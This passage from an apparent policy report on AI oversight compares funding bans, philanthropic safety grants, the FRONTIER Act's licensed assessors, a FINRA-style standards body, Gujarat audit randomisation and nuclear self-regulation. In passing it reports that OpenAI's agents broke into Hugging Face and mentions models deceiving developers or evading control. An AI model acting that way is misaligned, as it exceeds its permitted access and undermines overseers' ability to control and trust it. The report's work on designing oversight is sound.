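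Under the government's funding ban, scientists could still study natural strains, track influenza outbreaks, run computer models and experiment on isolated genes, as long as they did not produce an enhanced virus. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project in writing if it was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Ten of the 21 projects eventually received money through case-by-case exemptions.

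The exemptions covered nearly half of the projects, and the people who granted them ran the agencies that had wanted to fund the research. When the pause ended, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, called its replacement "just a way of regularizing the process". A funder that can exempt projects from its own ban needs some independence from its research programme, but these agencies had little.

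The government had planned to finish its review within a year, but the funding pause lasted three years and two months. NIH ended it on 19 December 2017 with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). From then on, a federal panel reviewed proposals to enhance potential pandemic viruses, and scientists had to show that no safer method would answer the same question. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, considered this test a loophole because only dangerous experiments can answer some questions. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, planned to propose the experiments his team had been unable to do during the pause, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

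The pause did not cover privately funded work because the government had only decided what it would pay for and had not prohibited any experiment. It invited researchers without federal money to join voluntarily, and Lipsitch argued that the moratorium should cover them too. Unlike the NIH Guidelines, the pause set no conditions on a university's privately funded research, so a university could continue the same work with private money and keep its other federal grants.

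The funding pause did, however, reach laboratories outside the United States. Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, had to suspend previously approved studies of two kinds of bird flu and hoped to resubmit them once the pause ended. Losing American funding can stop experiments at a Dutch laboratory that American law would not normally bind.

### The funding ban of July 2026

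The current policy is much broader. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent. The definition lists seven outcomes, such as making a vaccine less effective or recreating an extinct agent, and applies if the research could also cause serious harm to society. Research that might meet the definition can receive funding only after a new review body determines, normally within 90 days, that it does not.

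For federally funded scientists, this policy works much like the stop rule. A scientist whose experiment may meet the definition must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such research can lose current grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

The policy also has a better way of catching false statements than most voluntary AI commitments. Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposed work is dangerous, and each year the review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that work is not dangerous. Recipients must also confirm that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. This term comes from the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, so a false declaration could lead to a fraud case.

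Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must also look for dangerous research in their privately funded projects and report it every year. The government will therefore learn about some work that it has no power to ban. Institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, although failing to may count against them if they apply for funding later. The government acknowledges in a footnote that it would need further legislation to stop all such research by American organisations.

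Purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, also remains eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign country or organisation that the government has listed as a concern. The exemption for computational work could become important as AI models get better at biology. The policy directs the White House science office to set up a group to monitor the overlap between AI and biology, but it sets no threshold at which computational work would have to stop.

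It is too early to tell how well the ban works. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue their implementation guidance, and an earlier suspension of funding remains in force until they do.

### Why labs are harder to bind

NIH can impose rules on a university because the university needs NIH grants. Frontier labs get most of their money from investors and customers, so a foundation that threatens to withhold a safety grant has very little leverage over them.

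Investors and companies that rent out computing power are in a stronger position. A cloud provider could write the stop rule into its contract, reserving the right to suspend a training run if the model crosses a danger threshold. It might also follow the NIH Guidelines and apply the condition to all of the lab's models, including those trained elsewhere. A lab cannot train a frontier model without a great deal of computing power, so the threat of losing it would be serious.

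However, the provider would lose revenue whenever it enforced the condition, and a lab could switch to a less demanding provider. Investors have a similar conflict of interest, because a pause may reduce the value of their shares. UNN gave investor pressure as one reason for Anthropic's short 14-day waiting period.

The OpenAI Foundation can delay an OpenAI release through its safety committee, which no ordinary foundation could do. This power comes from its control of OpenAI, not from its grants, so the Foundation has no comparable power over Anthropic or Google.

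### Paying for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, gets much of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 amount. In August 2026, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

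Much of the increase comes from larger grants. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will research alignment. The funder's staff have also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research.

Redwood does work that might not happen without a philanthropic funder. Its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, for example, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. A lab has reasons to avoid paying for a critical investigation of itself, and a competitor would not be a credible investigator.

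Donors also pay for expertise that governments lack. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, notes that the government bodies responsible for testing frontier models in the United States, Britain and the EU depend on outside experts to fulfil even their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help fill such gaps. These grants help carry out policies that governments have already adopted.

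The labs also help fund outside research, but on a much smaller scale. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropic partners in late 2023. The fund has a little over $10 million and chose its latest projects from more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Coefficient Giving committed about 35 times the fund's total in a single month. The fund has distributed two rounds of grants and will spend the rest on narrowly defined projects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

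This comparison shows that the labs pay for only a small part of the safety research that other organisations do. It leaves out the labs' own safety teams, so it does not measure their total spending on safety. The labs also raise the cost of outside research by competing for the same people. Coefficient Giving now encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries and more computing power.

### The Alignment Project, from call to grants

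The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. It offered up to £1 million per project and opened for applications on 30 July 2025. According to AISI's *How to apply*, researchers had until 10 September to submit an expression of interest and would receive a first decision a week later. Shortlisted applicants then had to write a full proposal.

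On 20 February 2026 the UK government announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. The UK Government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put the fund at about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund averages roughly £450,000 per project. The process took just under seven months.

By contrast, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute only 12 days after first discussing it. The institute, which the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. An open call gives unknown researchers a better chance than a conversation with a funder does, but a new generation of AI models can appear in seven months. A proposal from August 2025 might have concerned models that the labs had replaced by the time the money arrived.

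The money pays for research but does not oblige any lab to use the results. If a project produced a better way of detecting when a model is deceiving its developers, a lab would decide whether to build the method into its training, and neither AISI nor the researchers could require it to.

A funder's plans can also change quickly. In February the government said a second round of the programme would open in the summer. AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had prepared for the second round can do little about this, because a government can announce a grant programme without promising anyone a grant.

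### Few funders, and ties to the labs

Critics of the current system worry that a few people decide what AI safety research gets done, and the funding figures support this. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed roughly ten times as much as the Alignment Project's first round. Many other funders give much less. One listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory for people seeking grants, typically gives between $5,000 and $200,000. If Coefficient Giving's staff overlook an important problem, few others could pay for a large research programme on it.

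Coefficient Giving has become less dependent on a single donor, Good Ventures. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors, over twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. This total covers all its causes, including global health. Having more donors makes its funding more secure, but does less to diversify its decisions if the same staff still recommend the grants. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, which makes decisions faster and presumably mistakes somewhat more likely.

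Researchers funded by the labs may avoid conclusions that would upset a company whose money they hope to receive again. The Alignment Project partly guards against this because AISI oversees project selection. OpenAI also said that its contribution would not influence which projects are chosen, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* from the news aggregator Particle.news. The Alignment Project has several funders, and OpenAI provided only about a fifth of the money.

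The bigger problem may be which research a fund agrees to support. In its first round, the AI Safety Fund would support research only on deployed versions of models, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This rule is practical because outsiders can get access to a deployed model fairly easily. But a study of the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in would not have qualified, however independent the selection panel was.

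Even a funder with no ties to the labs can have too much influence over its grantees. An organisation that hires dozens of people with a single large grant will find it hard to criticise the funder or reject its advice. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to grow, which will make them more vulnerable if its priorities change. Grants lasting two or three years help, because they give an organisation time to look for other support. Accepting money from labs would reduce the dependence on one foundation but create a conflict of interest for any organisation that investigates labs. For such an organisation, depending on a foundation that doesn't sell models is probably the lesser problem.

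### Where money works best

Funders are well suited to best-shot policies. In the earlier example, neither of two labs would pay 7 for a safeguard worth 5 to each. A foundation that cares about the total benefit can pay the 7 and give the safeguard to both.

A funder can also support many attempts at once. Suppose that each of the Alignment Project's 60 grants has an independent 1% chance of producing a major advance in safety. The chance of at least one success is then:

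1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

If each project has a 5% chance, the result is about 95%. These percentages are illustrative. Real projects often rely on the same ideas, so they are likely to fail together more often than the formula assumes, but the funder needs only one to work.

A weakest-link policy such as the stop rule needs every lab to comply. If there are ten frontier labs and each has an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A funder that guaranteed compliance at three labs would raise this to only 0.9⁷, or about 48%. The other seven could still ignore the rule, and a lab that does not want the funder's money loses nothing by refusing its conditions. The gain-of-function pause had the same limit, since privately funded laboratories could ignore it.

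Grants can still make a weakest-link policy easier to carry out. If research lowers the cost of a safeguard from 7 to 3, a lab that gains 5 from it has good reason to adopt it without outside pressure. Grants help less with the stop rule. Research can make the danger tests cheaper and more reliable, but it cannot recover the ground a lab loses to its competitors while it waits, which is the rule's main drawback.

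## Private assessors under government supervision

METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company invited them, and no federal law would stop it from ending their access. During 2026, US policymakers discussed how to make outside assessment compulsory while leaving the work to private bodies. One proposal is a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a single body that the labs would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The main alternative is a market of independent verification organisations, which the government would license and the biggest labs would have to hire.

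Either arrangement could pay for scarce experts and computing power without waiting for Congress to fund them, but the money would come from the companies being assessed. Other industries have worked this way for decades, with very mixed results.

### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules for them, inspects their records, sets qualifying exams for their staff and punishes misconduct. It receives no tax money and gets most of its income from fees on the firms, based on factors such as their revenue and trading volume.

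The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. FINRA's board also has more public members than industry members.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion puts a broker out of business because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one.

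A federal appeals court limited this power in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). It ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts how much government power a private body can use unsupervised. A private AI regulator that tried to bar a lab from the market would probably face the same challenge. It might have to wait for a federal agency to confirm its decision, which would reduce the speed that makes a private body attractive.

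### The proposal for an AI version

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes how it would work. Labs would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had proved effective, labs would have to go through it before deploying a model in the United States.

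The US is considering a board of independent technical experts to review top AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report. Government agencies and national laboratories would help develop the tests, and the industry would pay. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea.

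The White House was already reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create an independent regulator that reports to the SEC, as FINRA does. In July the president's chief of staff had the plan, and Trump had not yet looked at it. Claims Journal noted that it was still unclear which assessments the regulator would carry out, how the government would fund it and what the SEC would do. The SEC knows a great deal about supervising private regulators but has no obvious expertise in biological weapons or hacking.

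Labs had a practical reason to like the plan, because a standing body with published tests would at least be more predictable than the government had been in June. That month the government had restricted access to two Anthropic models and obtained changes to an OpenAI model before its release, and both companies thought it had overreacted.

FINRA's authority depends on compulsory membership, however, and the proposed AI body would start with voluntary membership. During the voluntary period, a lab could leave or ignore a bad result and continue selling its models. Hassabis's plan also leaves open who would decide that the process had proved itself. If the labs had a say, they could prolong the voluntary period for years.

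The pre-release review would also miss the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI used only for internal research. FINRA inspects firms' conduct all year, while an AI body that saw each model for 30 days would have a much narrower view. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend that labs also give access to internal models they have not deployed.

### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

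The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is a more detailed proposal. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party. The bill puts developers in three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one before.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
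| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside auditor check compliance every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation |

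Only developers in the top tier need a licensed assessor. This spares smaller companies the cost, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A lab that spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would not need an assessor, because a developer has to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds. The government could raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so if cheaper training methods let smaller developers build equally dangerous models, it would need a new law to cover them.

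A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors. Each applicant would submit a plan setting out its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would get labs to fix problems and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry.

The government would approve methods without having to invent them. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted this model of verification, argues that competing assessors can improve their tests faster than Congress can amend a law. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if its methods became obsolete, it lost its independence, or models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. In the last case, the assessor could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended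 an adequate fix that the lab failed to carry out.

### What the assessors would judge

The annual auditor checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework, while the licensed assessor decides whether that framework, and everything else the lab does to manage catastrophic risk, is good enough. A lab that perfectly follows weak rules would pass the audit but should fail the assessment.

The U.S. House bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, engaging in serious harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Protection is "acceptable" if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

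This standard gives assessors a lot of discretion. Suppose a model will probably bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected harm is:

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

An assessor who compares expected values would pass the model. Another might reasonably fail it because society could not easily recover from the worst case. Each applicant for a license proposes its own methods, so the Under Secretary could license both assessors, and the lab could hire the one more likely to pass the model.

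The bill is stronger on access to information. An assessor could ask for unredacted records, staff interviews and access to systems, and the lab would have to provide whatever the assessment reasonably needed. The lab could impose narrow security rules, but the assessor's report would have to describe any serious limits on the assessment. The assessment would also cover internal use, so it would include a dangerous research model that the lab never planned to sell.

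Assessors would report to the lab and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months, so the lab could not hold a bad report back from the government while it negotiated over the wording. If assessors concluded that new information overturned an earlier finding, they would have to send a supplementary report within seven days.

### After a bad assessment

If an assessor finds a weakness, it recommends a correction. The lab has 14 days to tell the assessor what it has done or plans to do, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the lab must send the government a summary that includes the assessor's judgment.

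A lab that refused to hire an assessor, denied it access or failed to respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But the July text includes no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, although the bill leaves the content of those rules almost entirely open.

The government would gain a much stronger power, to suspend a model, only if the danger were imminent. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days under a provisional order, or 90 days under a final order. The Secretary could renew a final order only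 after a new finding of danger. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier, before a catastrophe is imminent. The lack of this power is the bill's most serious weakness as a way of implementing the stop rule. A danger threshold is supposed to stop a model while there is still some margin for error, but an assessor might find that a model had crossed one without being able to show that a catastrophe was about to happen.

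The bill also protects assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the assessor's wilful misconduct had caused it. Without some protection, few small organisations would risk assessing a frontier model. But the immunity makes losing a licence the main penalty for careless work, so the system depends on an Under Secretary willing to revoke licences.

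That official would have a new and possibly weak office. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill never mentions the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that already works on AI testing. An earlier draft gave most of the new duties to CAISI's director. According to the post, CAISI is short of money and talent, especially after the recent departures of Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, but starting another office would probably not be an improvement.

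### The November revision

Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as outside audits, but the revision lets stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This is the biggest confirmed change, and it means that Illinois, which has its own audit duty, could require more of labs than Congress does.

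The revision would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) takes these details from Politico, which also reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

The July text already required guaranteed access for assessors. The main questions now are whether the government will assign assessors to labs and whether it will be able to order corrections before an emergency. Trahan's office had not released the revised bill's full text by 29 November, so the legal wording on both points could still change.

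*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the July bill was still in committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Outside assessment has a fairly good chance of surviving that process. Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo said at the same event that both the large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party audits.

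Anthropic has given Congress a competing draft. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, review each developer regularly and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The department could then halt a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The draft builds on Anthropic's June framework, which would cover developers of very large models with either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research. This test is better than the FRONTIER Act's because it would cover a lab that spends heavily but sells little.

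### California's certificates and auditor registry

California legislators considered private assessors before Congress did. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, also with Fathom's support. Under the original bill, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer could have used it in its defence if somebody sued over an injury or property damage.

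The legal defence would have given developers a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, since a certificate from any approved body would have offered the same protection. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it gives immunity only to the assessor, not to the lab.

As drafted in 2025, another California bill, AB 1405, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. Such a registry helps buyers find auditors and makes it harder for a dishonest auditor to start again under a new name. But enrolling is much easier than getting a licence under the FRONTIER Act, which requires an official to find the assessor's methods adequate.

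### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The FRONTIER Act's July text requires each lab to retain its own assessor, so in practice the lab chooses and pays the assessor. The best evidence on how this affects assessors' honesty comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire and pay a private firm to do a yearly environmental audit. The auditors measured air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could order a factory to close.

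*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system. The experiment randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years. The other 240 carried on hiring auditors as before.

The new system changed several things at once:

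- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could no longer choose one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and the fee was high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the factories without warning the auditors and measured the same pollutants again. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
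- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The researchers also ran back-checks at factories under the old system to see how honest its audits were. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. They reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in the air), while the back-checks put the true share at 59%.

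Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some firms audited factories in both groups, and they reported more honestly under the new system than under the old one in the same period. So the improvement did not come simply from picking better auditors.

By the end of the experiment, the factories under the new rules also polluted less than the others. The average difference was 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with how widely readings vary between factories. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

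Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment for the whole state. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot show which had the largest effect. A government that copied only the cheapest of these changes might get much less of the benefit.

### Why honesty can cost an assessor money

A simple calculation helps to explain the results from Gujarat. An assessor has a financial reason to hide a problem when:

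c × V > d × L

Here c is how much an honest but unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client, V is the client's value, d is the chance that someone discovers a false report, and L is what the assessor loses if that happens. Suppose a lab pays an assessor $20 million a year and would normally stay for five years, so V is $100 million. If an honest but unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, it costs the assessor $30 million on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of costing the assessor a licence worth $300 million, it costs only $15 million on average.

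Random assignment and central payment reduce c almost to zero, because the lab can no longer replace the assessor. Back-checks raise d. In this example, raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 15% would make dishonesty cost $45 million, enough to make honesty the better choice even if the lab still picks its assessor. These figures are invented. Many assessors would be honest even at a loss, but a regulator should not have to rely on that.

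Few labs would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier, which strengthens an assessor's incentive to keep each client. An accounting firm with thousands of clients can afford to lose one, but an assessor with only two labs as clients would lose half its business if one left.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when the assessed party can also choose its assessor. The agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and since the 1970s the issuers of the debt have usually paid for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged thousands of home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another.

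The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating, triple-A, to almost 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of the mortgage securities rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. Conflicts of interest do not explain all of these mistakes, because the agencies also used poor models of the housing market. But an agency that fixed its models and became stricter than its rivals would have lost customers to them.

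Congress considered a remedy similar to the one in Gujarat. In 2010 the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken and Roger Wicker that would have had a supervised board assign agencies to rate these securities. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never introduced an assignment system. The FRONTIER Act's supporters could meet similar resistance, because a company loses considerable influence when it can no longer choose who examines it.

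The two designs for AI handle the conflict of interest differently:

| Safeguard | Gujarat's experiment | FINRA-style body | FRONTIER Act, July text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choice of assessor | Random | None, since one body examines every lab | The lab chooses from licensed assessors |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | Industry funding | The lab retains the assessor directly |
| Repeat checks | At random | Not yet specified | The Under Secretary may order one at any time |
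| Incentive for accuracy | Extra pay in the second year | Not yet specified | Possible loss of licence |

A FINRA-style body has the advantage that a lab cannot choose a more lenient regulator. Its weakness is that a few large labs would provide most of its budget and could together press to cut it. Public members can outnumber industry members on the board, as they do at FINRA, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that the public members may also develop conflicts of interest.

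The FRONTIER Act would be fairly easy to improve. The Under Secretary could collect a fee from each very large developer, pay the assessors from a common fund and assign them in rotation. The bill already lets the government order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which amounts to a back-check. It should require these checks at random intervals, since an Under Secretary under political pressure might otherwise never order one. It should also prohibit paying assessors based on their results, as the July text does for the annual auditors. That text leaves the assessors' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

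### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry shows that self-regulation can work when there are few companies. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO regularly inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It grades the plant and gives the results to its management in confidence. A poor grade is expensive, and it is also embarrassing because chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with others.

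Joseph Rees, a political scientist, explained INPO's influence in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Operators believed that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant, so each had a strong interest in the safety of the others. They also bear a direct financial risk, because federal law requires all operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers.

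INPO still needed a government regulator behind it. It had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the management had not improved enough. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a severe assessment of its leadership, and the top executives soon left.

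Labs could copy the nuclear industry's confidential inspections and exchange of experienced staff. There are few enough companies to make this practical, and engineers from one lab would understand another's problems better than almost any outsider. But most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions and had little to lose by sharing what they knew. Labs compete for the same customers and researchers, and a rival's inspectors could learn valuable secrets. A lab might also gain customers from a rival's accident, unless the public blamed the whole industry.

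Confidentiality would also be harder to defend for AI. INPO's private grades work partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs its own inspections and publishes the results. The United States has no equivalent regulator for frontier models, so a confidential AI inspectorate could leave the public with very little information.

### The shortage of assessors and reliable tests

Even an honest assessor needs staff who can test a frontier model. Nguyen and colleagues expect talent to be the scarcest resource, because the expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Jacob Krell considered Anthropic's six embedded METR evaluators too few for one lab. Every very large developer would need a team, and the Under Secretary's office would need its own to judge the assessors' methods.

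The FRONTIER Act allows for this shortage. Assessors could subcontract specialised work, and the government's auditors would report to Congress every year on whether there were enough assessors. But a lab would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so compulsory assessment might begin 18 months or more after the bill became law, and it would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence.

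The tests are not very reliable either. Nguyen and colleagues point out that models outgrow benchmarks, that evaluators often don't report the uncertainty in their results and that a model can change after its certification. A back-check is also harder to interpret than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. Two honest assessors may disagree about a model's ability to deceive its developers. The government could reduce this problem by having the second assessor repeat the first one's tests on a saved copy of the same model, but if a test is flawed, both assessors would get the same wrong result.

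For this reason, the CFR proposal would certify a lab's safety processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. This is sensible while the science is immature, but a certificate would then provide little evidence about whether a particular model is dangerous, which the stop rule depends on.

The difficulties they analyse include measurement, access to models and the shortage of talent (which they group together), independence, national security and legitimacy. On national security, a body with early access to every lab's models would become a major target for spies, and some of its findings would be sensitive enough to classify. Competing assessors would spread this risk, since none would hold every lab's secrets, but they would also give spies more organisations to attack. The authors would set up a small group with security clearances and decide in advance which findings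 go to the public, the lab or the government.

American models are sold all over the world, but the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan may not accept safety standards from a body that American companies pay for. The proposal would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. This could make the results easier to trust abroad, although a larger board would probably decide more slowly.

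The plan's main remedy for the conflict of interest is to divide the funding by purpose. Labs would pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders could pay for defining what "safe" means. Institutions with a public-interest record, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would carry out the evaluations. Labs would also commit money and access together for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. The plan would work better than ordinary industry funding, but it needs a government or foundation willing to pay for the standards indefinitely.

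### Could insurers do the job?

An insurer has a better reason to be accurate than an assessor who only collects a fee, because it loses money if it underestimates a risk. It can charge a careless lab more, require safeguards or refuse cover. The nuclear industry already combines insurance with inspection. Its mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes INPO's evaluations into account when it sets premiums.

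Some companies are trying this for everyday uses of AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines a safety standard and audits with insurance for businesses that deploy AI agents. Agents that give wrong refunds or leak customer data cause fairly small losses, and insurers can learn from many such cases. But the Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some business policies, so the industry is not eager to take on larger risks.

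Catastrophes are much harder to insure. There is no record of past losses from which to calculate a premium, and one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. The insurer's liability also stops at the limit of the policy. Suppose a lab has $1 billion of cover and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage:

- Expected loss to the insurer: 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million
- Expected loss to everyone: 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

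The insurer would bear only 1% of the expected damage, so it would gain nothing by paying $50 million for a safeguard that eliminated the risk, even though the safeguard would be worth $1 billion to society.

A shared pool could narrow this gap. If a law required every lab to help pay for losses above the limit, as nuclear operators must, each lab would have a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety and to want strict assessors for all of them. The current proposals give labs little reason to want such assessors.

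## US states: California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed a law on licensed assessors or any other law designed for frontier models, but three states have passed frontier-model laws. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. All three require labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to a state office, but none lets that office halt a model because it is dangerous.

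In 2024 California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Elon Musk and some prominent AI researchers supported the bill, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He then convened experts to work out more practical protections, which became the basis for SB 53, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The new law is mostly about disclosure, and New York and Illinois copied much of it.

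### What the three laws share

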